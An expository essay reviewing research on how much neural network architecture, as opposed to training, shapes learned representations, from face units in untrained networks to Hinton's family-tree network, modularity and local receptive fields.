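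"Untrained" doesn't always mean the same thing. The group's first report, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), used a trained AlexNet with the weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling destroys the filters that training built but keeps the mixture of large and small weights it produced. The 2021 work used a randomly initialised network, so training could not have contributed to its result.

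*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* repeats the finding, so some sensitivity to number comes before any learning. But the untrained units mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, whereas real neurons cover the middle of the range more evenly. The untrained units' responses also varied more than those of units in the trained network. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* describes networks that learn without a teacher and traces number sense to constraints from both the architecture and learning.

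Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, did a similar experiment with faces. They removed AlexNet's classifying layers, drew the remaining weights at random, and showed 100 such networks grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last remaining layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (standard deviation 63 between networks) responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. These units also responded more to faces in several sets of pictures that Baek and colleagues had not used to find them. The first two layers had almost no such units.

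Baek and colleagues then varied the spread of the random weights from 5 to 200 per cent of the usual value, and the number of face units hardly changed. This test is weaker than it seems because AlexNet's units output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass the total on unchanged. If the biases are zero, halving every weight mostly shrinks all the responses together, so a unit that preferred faces still does.

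They also report that a classifier using only the face units could tell faces from other pictures almost as well as one using the whole layer. But the classifier, the last step of the system, was trained on labelled pictures.

Faces are not very special in these networks. The sample that Baek and colleagues analysed most closely had 465 face units, 772 horn units and 7 hand units. They also tested 1,000 classes of photograph and found selective units for 39 of them. Classes whose pictures clustered tightly in the network's responses tended to have more of these units (the correlation was 0.59), and they suggest that faces have many selective units because their layout is simple. If so, the selectivity comes partly from the pictures, and the random layers make it visible.

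In the preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) dispute the claim that random networks have such units. They tested networks with the pictures that neuroscientists use to locate face, body and scene areas in human brains, set a much stricter threshold, and checked the units they found on a second set of pictures. None of their 20 untrained networks (four architectures with five seeds each) met the criterion across the three categories, while trained networks reliably did. Some units appeared at a lower threshold, but their preferences didn't consistently hold for the second set of pictures.

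Much of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Random networks contain units with a mild preference for faces, while strong preferences seem to need training. The two groups do disagree about whether the mild preferences persist with new pictures, which may depend on the pictures used. A fair baseline requires at least the same threshold and pictures for the trained and untrained networks.

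Other researchers compare a whole layer with an area of the brain. They measure how differently the layer responds to the two images in each pair, do the same with brain scans, and correlate the two sets of differences. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained convolutional network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than the same architecture trained by backpropagation. The match was weak, with a correlation of 0.053. The trained network classified 75 per cent of test images correctly and the untrained one 10 per cent. The comparison might have been unfair because the untrained network lacked the activity averages that its rescaling layers would have collected during training. When the researchers supplied those averages, the untrained network still matched V1 better with all five seeds.

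In inferior temporal cortex, an area further along that responds to whole objects, the same experiment detected no difference between trained and untrained networks. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues did find a difference when they tested nine architectures in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. The trained versions accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variation in that area than the untrained versions. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) found that random weights fit the responses of V2, the second visual area, less well than learned ones. These results suggest that training matters least for the earliest visual area, though the experiments used different networks and images.

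A network with random weights can still reflect its designer's aims. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for the convolutional architectures that best matched the brain. Even with random weights, the selected architectures matched it better than trained classification networks did. Although no learning rule had set their weights, the search had selected the architectures for the same property that the investigators then measured.

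### Why no percentage divides the credit

The difference between the trained and untrained scores is not a reliable measure of what learning contributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an investigator scores how well the hidden units of four networks separate faces from other objects.

| | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain architecture | 10 | 40 |
| Convolutional architecture | 30 | 90 |

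Going from the untrained plain network to the trained convolutional one raises the score by 80 points. If the investigator trains the plain network first, training adds 30 points and the change of architecture adds the other 50. If the architecture changes first, that change adds 20 points and training adds 60. So training accounts for 37.5 per cent of the gain in the first order and 75 per cent in the second, although the four measurements are the same.

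The reason is that training and architecture interact. Training alone adds 30 points and the architecture alone adds 20, which would bring the score to 60. The remaining 30 points appear only when both are present. An investigator could split them evenly, but that would be a convention rather than a finding about the networks. Even the size of the interaction depends on whether gains are measured in points or ratios. Training adds twice as many points to the convolutional network's score as to the plain one's, but it triples the convolutional network's score and quadruples the plain one's.

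The same caution applies to real measurements. Storrs and colleagues found that trained networks account for 57 per cent more variation than untrained ones, so the untrained ones reach about 64 per cent of the trained level. A different architecture or kind of training could change that figure, so it doesn't mean that the architecture is 64 per cent responsible for the match.

Training can make a network's face units more or less selective, depending on the training images. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of images and then measured how selective its face units were. Selectivity rose when they added face pictures to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It fell when they used only classes with no recognisable faces, and when they used ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no label for them.

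## Bottlenecks and the family-tree network

The two main examples in the 1986 letter in *Nature* are the symmetry detector and Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network, which stores facts about who is related to whom. After training, some of the family-tree network's hidden units respond to a person's nationality or generation, although neither is in the input. But Hinton had also designed the network so that all the information about a person has to pass through a layer of six units. Researchers call this kind of layer a bottleneck because it has fewer units than the layers it connects. The nationality and generation units could be due to training, to the bottleneck, or to something else in the design.

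### Two families and 576 weights

The facts come from two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria married James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur married Margaret, and Jennifer married Charles. The Italian family has the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart.

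Each fact links two people through one of twelve relationships, such as father, niece or aunt. The network receives a person and a relationship, for example "Colin" and "has aunt", and has to turn on the output unit for the answer. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) counts 104 facts. Each of the four grandchildren has two aunts and two uncles, so eight questions have two right answers, and the network has to give both at once.

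The network has one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. The person inputs feed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship inputs feed a separate group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which is followed by a penultimate layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person.

| Connections | Units joined | Weights |
|---|---|---|
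| Person inputs to person group | 24 × 6 | 144 |
| Relationship inputs to relationship group | 12 × 6 | 72 |
| Both groups to central layer | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| Central layer to penultimate layer | 12 × 6 | 72 |
| Penultimate layer to outputs | 6 × 24 | 144 |
| Total | | 576 |

Because Hinton kept the two groups apart, the first layer of connections had 216 weights. It would have had 432 if he had connected all 36 inputs to all 12 units in the next layer.

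Each person has a separate input unit, so Colin's input is no more like his sister's than an Italian grandmother's. Hinton chose this encoding to remove any clue about which people belong together. It also makes the person group easy to interpret, because only one person input is on at a time and a hidden unit's response to Colin therefore depends on its bias and the single weight from Colin's input.

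### What the six units came to encode

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps, and it learned all of them. In the person group, unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person came from. Most units besides unit 1 ignored nationality, so Colin and his Italian counterpart Alfonso had very similar codes. A weight change that helped with a question about Colin therefore tended to help with the same question about Alfonso.

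Surprisingly, none of the six units in the person group encoded sex. Hinton thought this was probably because of the relationships he chose. Words like "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer, and one unit in the relationship group only predicted that, so the sex of the person in the question was redundant. He expected that a word like "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode it. The designer's choice of twelve relationship words therefore seems to have determined whether the person group encoded sex.

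The features that Hinton identified don't explain everything the network does, such as how it picks out Colin's aunts, Margaret and Jennifer. Both are English women of the middle generation, but so is his mother, Victoria. Branch doesn't separate her from the aunts either, because one aunt belongs to each side of the family. The network must have used some further distinction, perhaps in the person units that Hinton left unlabelled.

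To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton added weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change. Over 1,500 sweeps, a weight that does nothing to reduce the error falls to about 5 per cent of its starting value, so the weights that are still large at the end are the useful ones. The network could also learn the facts without weight decay, and its error then became negligible after 573 sweeps.

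Weight decay can also make units harder to tell apart. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, so two units with a weight of 2 each incur a smaller penalty (4 + 4 = 8) than one unit with a weight of 4 (16). Hinton noticed that two units sometimes developed very similar weights and together did what one could have done.

He trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested it on the four facts he had held back. One run got all four right and the other got three. The letter in *Nature* mentions only that Rumelhart and colleagues' network generalised correctly to all four. Seven correct answers out of eight, on only four questions, are not much evidence, but they are much better than guessing among 24 people would produce. The network also couldn't have succeeded by relying on which people tend to occur together, because the person in each test question had never occurred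 with the right answer during training. In every test the network slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family, which suggests that it was using what it had learned about one family to answer questions about the other. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes this as arguably learning by analogy.

### What a narrow layer can explain

Six units that are either on or off have 64 patterns, so they can give each of 24 people a different one without standing for anything general. Even five units would be enough, with 32 patterns. Hinton could have given the people distinct patterns on six units in about 10^41 ways, almost all of them meaningless. The real units have graded activities, so they allow even more patterns.

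The network as a whole probably had room to memorise the facts too. In a later survey, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton puts the storage capacity of a network at about two bits per weight, which would be about 1,150 bits here. Picking one of 24 people takes about 4.6 bits, so the answers to 100 questions take about 460 bits, or slightly more because some questions have two answers. This rough estimate gives no reason to think that a lack of space forced the network to find general features.

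The same survey describes a kind of network that helps to isolate the effect of narrowness. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input at its output. If its middle layer has fewer units than its input, it has to find a compact code. When all the units are linear, meaning that they pass on their weighted sums unchanged, one can work out exactly what the best code is. Let $x_c$ be the input in case $c$, measured from its average, $W$ the weights into the middle layer and $V$ the weights out of it. The error is

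$$E = \sum_c \lVert x_c - VWx_c \rVert^2$$

This error is smallest when the middle layer keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, called the principal components. Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, scaled to the same length, have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. An autoencoder with one hidden unit therefore keeps the sum and loses the difference, which preserves 90 per cent of the total variance.

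With several hidden units, training determines which directions the layer keeps but not what each unit stands for. Replacing $W$ with $AW$ and $V$ with $VA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the output unchanged, so each unit may respond to a mixture of components.

Suppose a linear autoencoder with six hidden units were trained to reproduce Hinton's 24 person inputs, each appearing equally often. Once the average is subtracted, these inputs vary equally in every remaining direction. Nothing in them favours nationality over any other way of dividing the people, so the autoencoder would keep an arbitrary set of six directions. It has the same input encoding and narrow layer as the person group in Hinton's network, but it isn't trained on the questions about relatives. Those questions make generation more useful in Hinton's network than an arbitrary grouping.

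Narrowness does make some groupings harder for the rest of the network to use. A single unit in the next layer can separate two sets of people only if a flat boundary divides their codes. For $N$ people with codes on $d$ units, if the codes have no special alignment, the number of divisions that such a unit can make is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

There are about 16.8 million ways to divide 24 people into a "yes" group and a "no" group. With arbitrary codes on six units, a single unit in the next layer can make only about 1.7 per cent of these divisions. With codes on 12 units it can make about 66 per cent, and with 23 or more it can make them all. A narrow layer therefore favours codes arranged around the divisions that matter for the task, but the layer's width doesn't determine which divisions those are.

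The separate input groups, by contrast, guaranteed that the network would contain a code for each person that didn't depend on the question. The person group never receives the relationship, so it has to give Colin the same code whether the question is about his father or his aunt. If Hinton had included the other 216 weights, a unit could have responded to Colin only when the question was about aunts. He had argued for units dedicated to one role in a fact before he built the network, and he called his choice of layers "somewhat arbitrary".

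Learning must account for much of what the code contains. In an untrained network, the 24 weights into a unit are in random order, and the chance that all the English people fall on one side and all the Italians on the other is about one in 1.35 million. Training could produce such a division only because the facts were regular. If Hinton had shuffled the answers among the questions at random, the network might still have memorised them, but neither generation nor nationality would have helped. Training the same network with 3, 12 and 24 units in the person group would directly test whether width affects which features appear.

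### Other random starts

Dreyfus and Dreyfus object that Hinton analysed the cases in which the units happened to be readable. They say calculations with his model show that it can also learn from some random starting weights "without any obvious use of these everyday features". They don't say how many sets of starting weights they mean or how they looked for the features. They add that people already think about families in terms of generation and nationality, so Hinton picked a subject in which familiar features were likely to appear.

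They also argue that an interpretation can always be found if one is willing to invent names. Any hidden unit responds to some set of inputs, and one can call that set a feature. But the set may change when the network learns one more fact, in which case the feature was never a stable part of the subject matter. It is reasonable to demand this stability of Hinton's units, and easy to test for it by training the network on the four remaining facts and checking whether unit 1 still separates the English from the Italians.

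cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, an informal replication, gives some evidence on how much the starting weights matter. It used Hinton's layer sizes with ten seeds, and six runs learned all the training facts. The ten runs averaged 1.9 correct answers out of four on held-out facts, well below Hinton's scores. But the replication also changed the activation functions, the objective and the shape of the trees, and it left out weight decay, so the difference may not come from the seeds.

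cybertronai examined one of the three runs with the best held-out scores. In that run, the person group encoded nationality, generation and branch. Three units separated the nationalities, and two of them also helped to separate the branches. Generation was spread over two other units. Someone looking for one unit per feature might have concluded that the network made no obvious use of these features. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's claim could therefore hold for individual units but not for the layer as a whole.

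Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, compared whole codes rather than single units. Each network learned a code for every member of the Kennedy, Nehru-Gandhi or Rothschild family, and its decoder used two people's codes to predict which of 18 relationships held between them. They started each experiment from 200 random initialisations and analysed only the networks that learned the training data perfectly: 52 for the Kennedys, 194 for the Nehru-Gandhis and 85 for the Rothschilds.

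Most of the codes reflected generation and gender. The appearance of gender here supports Hinton's explanation of why it was missing from his person group. These networks had to infer the relationship, and distinguishing a father from a mother requires information about the parent's sex.

To compare two networks, the researchers fitted a transformation that could shift, stretch, rotate and slightly bend one network's codes, then fed the transformed codes to the other network's decoder. The decoder often worked well, which means the networks had arranged the people in similar ways, even if no unit in one matched a unit in the other.

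A simpler version of the experiment better shows how often the same arrangement recurs. When the networks learned only who descends from whom, many placed people on a plane so that a person's descendants all lay inside a cone starting at that person. The investigators wrote a decoder by hand that used this rule. Among the networks that had learned the training data perfectly, it was at least 99 per cent accurate for 171 of 199 on the Nehru-Gandhi tree, 124 of 190 on the Rothschild tree and 57 of 123 on the Kennedy tree. Training clearly favours the cone, but the decoder fell short of that accuracy on more than half of the successful Kennedy networks. These figures provide some of the evidence that Dreyfus and Dreyfus's remark lacked.

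The same experiments varied the width and depth of the decoder and the amount of weight decay. A decoder that was too small couldn't learn the training facts, and one that was too large learned them but did worse on new ones. Baek, Li and Tegmark suggest that networks find general features when resources are scarce enough to discourage memorising. This fits the idea that narrowness helps, although they varied the size of the decoder, which reads the codes, rather than the number of units that hold them.

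They also found that large language models often represent gender most prominently when answering questions about the Kennedys, followed by some information about generation. Each layer in these models has far more units than the family has people, so such features can't require a bottleneck as tight as Hinton's. But the models were trained on a lot of text in which first names and pronouns indicate a person's sex, while Hinton's network was trained only on the relationships.

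### Narrow layers with shared or named units

Making a layer narrower can also make its units harder to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks to pass features through a layer with fewer units than features. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than the layer had units, which is called superposition.

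Five features can share two units if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Suppose an output unit for each feature measures how far the activity points in that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and outputs zero if the result is negative. When one feature is on, its own output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its two neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two get a negative total, so they also output zero. Two numbers are therefore enough to identify which of the five features is on. But if two features that are not neighbours are on together, both of their outputs fall to zero, and the only active output is 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31, for the feature between them, which is off.

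Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. In the family-tree network, every person has a nationality, a generation and a branch, so packing these features into fewer units would cause constant interference. This may be partly why Hinton could read some of his units so easily, and why his success is a poor guide to networks whose features are rarely active.

A designer who wants readable units can also decide in advance what each one will represent. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with concept bottleneck models. To identify a bird in a photograph, the model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as wing colour, and then names the species from those predictions alone. A user can correct a predicted concept and see whether the answer changes. Each unit's meaning is organisation imposed directly by the designer, who supplies both the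 unit and its label.

Even then, a unit can carry more information than its label suggests. The predictions are usually graded scores. If two species both have black wings, the model might give 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other, and the last step could use the difference to tell them apart. The user would read both scores as "black wings" and miss the reason for the answer. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported this kind of leakage in 2021. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the signal in this example, but even yes-or-no units can encode unintended information if training rewards the model for its final answer as well as for correct concepts.

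Marvin Minsky considers narrow connections on a larger scale, between whole networks inside a mind. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990), he expects a large reasoning system to consist of specialised parts, densely connected inside but with relatively few connections between them. Many parts could take turns using a bus, a narrow set of shared lines. He thinks this might do more than save wiring "if the separate signals on that bus were to represent meaningful symbols", but he doesn't claim that narrow lines would make signals meaningful. He also says that his arguments for sparse connections suggest but do not prove that the parts would be connected this way.

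Minsky worried that nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its weights, and that this problem gets worse as the knowledge spreads over more units. He wanted a mechanism to favour simpler and more localised knowledge, to counteract the build-up of many weak connections. Weight decay partly does this by shrinking weights that aren't useful, though it can also split one task between two units.

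He expected few connections between distant parts because he thought a part that manages others can't deal with all their internal details and has to work with summaries. What belongs in a summary depends on what the part receiving it has to use it for. In Hinton's network, the six units that encoded the person in the question passed on that person's nationality and generation but not their sex, which the central layer didn't need.

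## Connectivity constraints and specialised parts

Minsky's sparsely connected parts and Hinton's separate groups for people and relationships both depend on a connectivity constraint, a rule about which units may be connected or must share weights. The rule limits what each part can receive and pass on. But training determines what each part does within those limits, and two separate parts may end up doing the same work.

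### Recognising a shape and locating it

In monkeys and other primates, one pathway through the visual cortex identifies objects and another processes their location. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, tested whether such a division has a computational advantage. Their networks received a 5 × 5 grid of cells, each on or off, containing one of nine 3 × 3 shapes. Each shape fits in nine positions, so there were 81 images. For each image, the network had to output both the shape and its position.

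In some networks, every hidden unit fed every output unit. In others, the hidden units formed two groups, one feeding only the outputs for shape and the other only the outputs for position.

The split might help because a hidden unit that serves both tasks receives error signals from both, and these can cancel. Suppose an output unit for shape has an error signal of 0.1, an output unit for position has one of −0.1, and the hidden unit's weight to each is 0.2. The two contributions, 0.02 and −0.02, sum to zero, so the weights into the hidden unit don't change for that image, although both answers were wrong. In a split network, each hidden unit receives error signals from only one task.

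Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting improved performance only in some circumstances. If both groups had enough units, the split networks developed more efficient internal representations. But the designer has to divide a fixed number of hidden units between position and shape, and a poor division can leave one task with too few and the other with more than it needs. In an undivided network, training can determine how much of the hidden layer each task uses.

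In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) simulated populations of networks that learned this task and passed on their architectures if they did well. Split architectures could evolve when the networks learned by reducing the squared error. But *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, also by Bullinaria, reports that even better networks without a split could emerge when the networks reduced the cross-entropy instead.

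The two measures treat a badly wrong output very differently. For a logistic output unit with activation $y$ and target $d$, the error signals are

$$\text{squared error: } (d-y)\,y(1-y), \qquad \text{cross-entropy: } d-y$$

If the target is 1 and the activation is 0.01, the error signal is about 0.0098 with squared error and 0.99 with cross-entropy, which is a hundred times as large. If each shape has its own output unit, each unit should be on for only 9 of the 81 images. It can quickly learn to stay off, and with squared error it is then slow to learn when to turn on. This may be why conflicting error signals did more harm with squared error.

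Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint found a similar pattern in 2002. When they required fast learning, evolution favoured modular networks more strongly, but only when they used squared error as the objective. The advantage of the split therefore came partly from the designer's choice of objective and isn't a general property of the two visual tasks.

### Letting training assign the tasks

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto tried a less rigid design on the same task in 1991. Their system contained several separate networks, called experts, and a gating network that controlled how much each expert contributed. If expert $i$ gives the output $y_i$ and the gating network gives it the share $g_i$, the output of the whole system is

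$$y = \sum_i g_i\, y_i, \qquad \sum_i g_i = 1$$

The experts compete to learn each training pattern, as Jacobs and Jordan explain in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, and different experts therefore come to learn different patterns. In one common version of the method, an expert's share of the learning on a given pattern is

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-E_i}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-E_j}}$$

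where $E_i$ is half the expert's squared error. Suppose that two experts start with equal shares, and their values of $E$ are 0.1 and 0.5. The better expert gets 60 per cent of the learning on this pattern and the other gets 40. Training also moves the gating network towards those shares for similar inputs. The better expert then improves faster, and a small early lead can grow into a division of labour.

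Training determines which expert handles shapes, without anyone having to specify it. But the designers supplied the separate experts, the gating network and the competition, which together make some division likely. They can also influence the assignment. In later simulations with this kind of architecture, networks that received the image through small, non-overlapping patches tended to win tasks about categories, while those with large, overlapping patches tended to win tasks that depended on exact distances or particular shapes.

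Bullinaria says it is difficult to set up a system of gated experts without a bias towards modularity. When he removed the bias and let the architecture and learning parameters evolve, the result again depended on whether the networks reduced squared error or cross-entropy.

### Specialisation without assigned groups

According to Bullinaria, gradient descent tends to spread processing over all the units in an ordinary hidden layer, and modules don't form by themselves. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that would make units specialise without a designer assigning them to groups.

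One possible cause of specialised parts is that different tasks need different features. In 2022 Dobs and colleagues asked whether the human brain separates face recognition from object recognition for a computational reason. *A tale of two lexica*, which applies the same question to words, reports that they trained two networks with the same convolutional architecture, one on faces and one on objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. So the best features for recognising faces are not the best ones for recognising objects, and a brain that has to do both might benefit from separate units. But Dobs and colleagues trained each network on only one task, so this comparison alone can't show that a single network trained on both would divide its units between them.

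Connection length is another candidate. In 2005, Bowers and Bullinaria simulated networks that grew from artificial stem cells, with connections extending along chemical gradients. The networks had to do the what-and-where task, and modules appeared only when the simulation limited connection length and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. A hidden unit close to the shape outputs could then reach them but not the position outputs. The designers hadn't assigned that unit to shapes, but the modules depended on where they had placed the outputs.

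Bullinaria points out a difficulty in applying such results to the brain. Short connections may have evolved because they are an efficient way to build the best architecture. Or the brain may need short connections for other reasons, such as limited space, and its architecture may be the best one possible under that limit. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a model with the limit built in.

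Specialised units can also form without any rule about connections. *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* derives conditions on the task under which each unit should represent a single variable, assuming that activity can't be negative and should use little energy.

Mixing two variables in one unit takes more energy when their lowest values can occur together. Suppose that each variable can be −1 or 1, and the unit's activity follows their sum. If both can be −1 at once, the unit has to add 2 to the sum to avoid negative activity, which raises its activity in every other case as well. If they are never both −1, the sum never falls below zero and nothing has to be added. The extra energy is needed even when the variables are correlated, as long as both are occasionally −1 at once.

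### Separate modules that do the same work

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested how separate modules have to be before they do different jobs. They built networks from two modules of 25 units each, with dense connections inside each module and only a fraction $p$ of the 625 possible connections in each direction between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. Which of the two digits the network had to name depended on whether both were odd, both were even, or one was odd and the other even.

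This task suits a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit and needs to pass on only one bit, for whether the digit is odd or even.

To describe the wiring, Béna and Goodman used a standard measure, $Q$, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random. For two equal modules it is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

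It ranges from 0, when every possible connection exists, to 0.5, when the modules are completely separate.

| Connections in each direction | $p$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

They measured specialisation in three ways. In the first, they froze the trained network and trained another to identify each digit from the activity of each module. In the second, they trained a network to identify the digits from both modules together and then silenced one module. In the third, they kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar a module's activity remained.

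All three measures gave a similar result. Specialisation was weak even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. This may be because information about a digit can still pass easily between modules, so training does not favour keeping it inside one. The table shows that when $Q$ is 0.4, 69 connections still run in each direction, far more than a single bit needs. $Q$ also barely changes between six connections and one, so it does little to distinguish networks in the range where specialisation changes most.

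The number of connections mattered most for specialisation when each module received only one digit. When both modules received both digits, the size of the modules mattered more, and they specialised when a single module was too small to recognise both digits. A narrow layer before the output also increased specialisation. The modules hardly specialised if the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit made the other much easier to predict. They specialised more when they received letters from two different sets.

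The design of the output affected specialisation in a way that the three measures only partly captured. When each module had its own output and the more confident module gave the answer, one module often made most of the decisions. It had to be able to predict both digits, so it counted as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that having one module decide while the other supplies context is arguably also a kind of specialisation.

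A module's specialisation can also change while the network is processing a single pair of digits. The networks ran for several time steps, and when many connections joined the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It kept falling when the images were noisy, which made further communication useful. The networks were small and their task was simple, but the results show that a wiring diagram alone can't establish that separate modules have separate functions.

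### Convolution as two constraints

Convolutional filters constrain a network in two ways. Each hidden unit connects only to a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share weights. The 5 × 5 images of the what-and-where task are small enough to show how much these constraints restrict the network. A 3 × 3 filter fits into such an image in nine positions, so applying it everywhere takes nine hidden units. The table leaves out biases and includes a 28 × 28 image for comparison.

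| | 5 × 5 image, 3 × 3 filter | 28 × 28 image, 5 × 5 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 9 | 576 |
| Weights with all connections | 225 | 451,584 |
| Weights with local connections | 81 | 14,400 |
| Weights with local connections and sharing | 9 | 25 |

Local connections prevent a hidden unit from comparing distant parts of the image, so a later layer has to make those comparisons. Because the weights are shared, the layer can't learn one filter for the top of the image and a different one for the bottom, but training on an image with a shape in one corner also teaches the network to detect that shape in the other corners.

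In the what-and-where task, a convolutional layer could have one filter for each shape. The filter that responded most strongly would identify the shape, and the position of the responding unit would give the shape's location. The designer would have solved much of the location problem by arranging the units in the same layout as the image. Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in convolutional networks with random weights, so these constraints have effects even before training.

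A fully connected layer of the same size, in which every hidden unit connects to every pixel, could compute the same thing if it had a weight of zero for every pixel outside a unit's patch and the same set of weights inside every patch. Convolution therefore doesn't let that layer compute anything new, but it helps a great deal in practice. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, note that convolutional networks perform better on images than fully connected ones and need fewer examples. They also say that fully connected networks don't develop convolutional structure on their own when they learn to classify ordinary images. D'Ascoli and colleagues had earlier found that gradient descent from a random fully connected start doesn't reach convolutional solutions.

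### Local filters that come from the data

Ingrosso and Goldt asked whether different images would lead a fully connected network to develop local filters. Such a network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, the network could learn equally well, with its weights shuffled to match. So if its hidden units come to respond to small patches, the information about which pixels are neighbours must have come from the images.

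The investigators generated artificial 28 × 28 images in two steps. First they drew random values $z$ from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in such a way that nearby pixels tended to have similar values. Then they changed each value with

$$x = \frac{\psi(gz)}{Z(g)}$$

where $\psi$ is a function that levels off at both ends and $Z(g)$ keeps the overall variation constant. A large $g$ pushes most pixels close to one of two extreme values, which gives the image sharp edges. The network had to distinguish images whose pixels were correlated over short distances from images whose pixels were correlated over distances twice as long.

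A network with 100 hidden units learned to do this with more than 98 per cent accuracy. About half of its hidden units developed local filters, with large weights only in a small region. The others had wave-like patterns across the whole image. To measure how local a filter was, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

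A filter with a single non-zero weight scores 1. One with equal weights on a 5 × 5 patch and zeros elsewhere scores 0.04, and one with equal weights on all 784 pixels scores about 0.001.

For comparison, they trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. It was only slightly less accurate, but none of its filters became local. The local filters therefore depended on the edges, which create relationships among larger groups of pixels that correlations between pairs don't capture.

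A simplified model with one hidden unit helps to explain the difference. Leaving out the average over the two classes of image, its weights change at the rate

$$\dot{w} = a\,Cw + b\,\Delta T(w,w,w)$$

Here $C$ contains the correlations between pairs of pixels, $\Delta T$ contains the relationships among four pixels that pairs can't account for, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers that don't depend on the pixel. The correlations between pairs are the same everywhere in the image, so the first term favours waves that cover all of it. The second term is zero for Gaussian images. It depends on products of three weights, so doubling the weights in a region makes its effect there eight times as large. If the second term makes weights grow, a region whose weights are slightly larger can outgrow the rest.

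With enough hidden units, the local filters covered the image and closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The fully connected network was not constrained to share weights, so training produced the similar filters at different positions. But the researchers had designed the images to have the same statistics at every position.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) worked out more precisely which data produce local filters in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*. For images whose statistics are the same at every position and whose distant pixels are nearly independent, they found that whether the filters become local depends on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values. This is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution. If every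 pixel is equally likely to be −1 or 1, it is 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible value. Distributions with rare extreme values have positive excess kurtosis.

Their theory predicts local filters when the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative and none when it is sufficiently positive. They trained a single hidden unit from 30 random starts on each of several kinds of data. The results closely followed this prediction and varied very little between starts, so the data determined whether the filter became local. The initial weights determined where it formed, and in another test their equation predicted the exact position in 26 of 28 runs from different initial weights.

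They also found that non-Gaussian data don't always produce local filters. With elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, the filters remained wave-like even when the data were far from Gaussian. In a network with ten hidden units and all its weights free to change, some units stayed wave-like even with data that favoured local filters. Unlike many cells in the visual cortex, the local filters did not respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle.

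Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, tested the idea on photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Pellegrini and Biroli had already found that repeated pruning produces local filters in fully connected networks. The procedure trains the network, deletes the 30 per cent of remaining weights closest to zero, resets the others to their values from early in training, and trains again. After ten rounds, 2.8 per cent of the weights remain.

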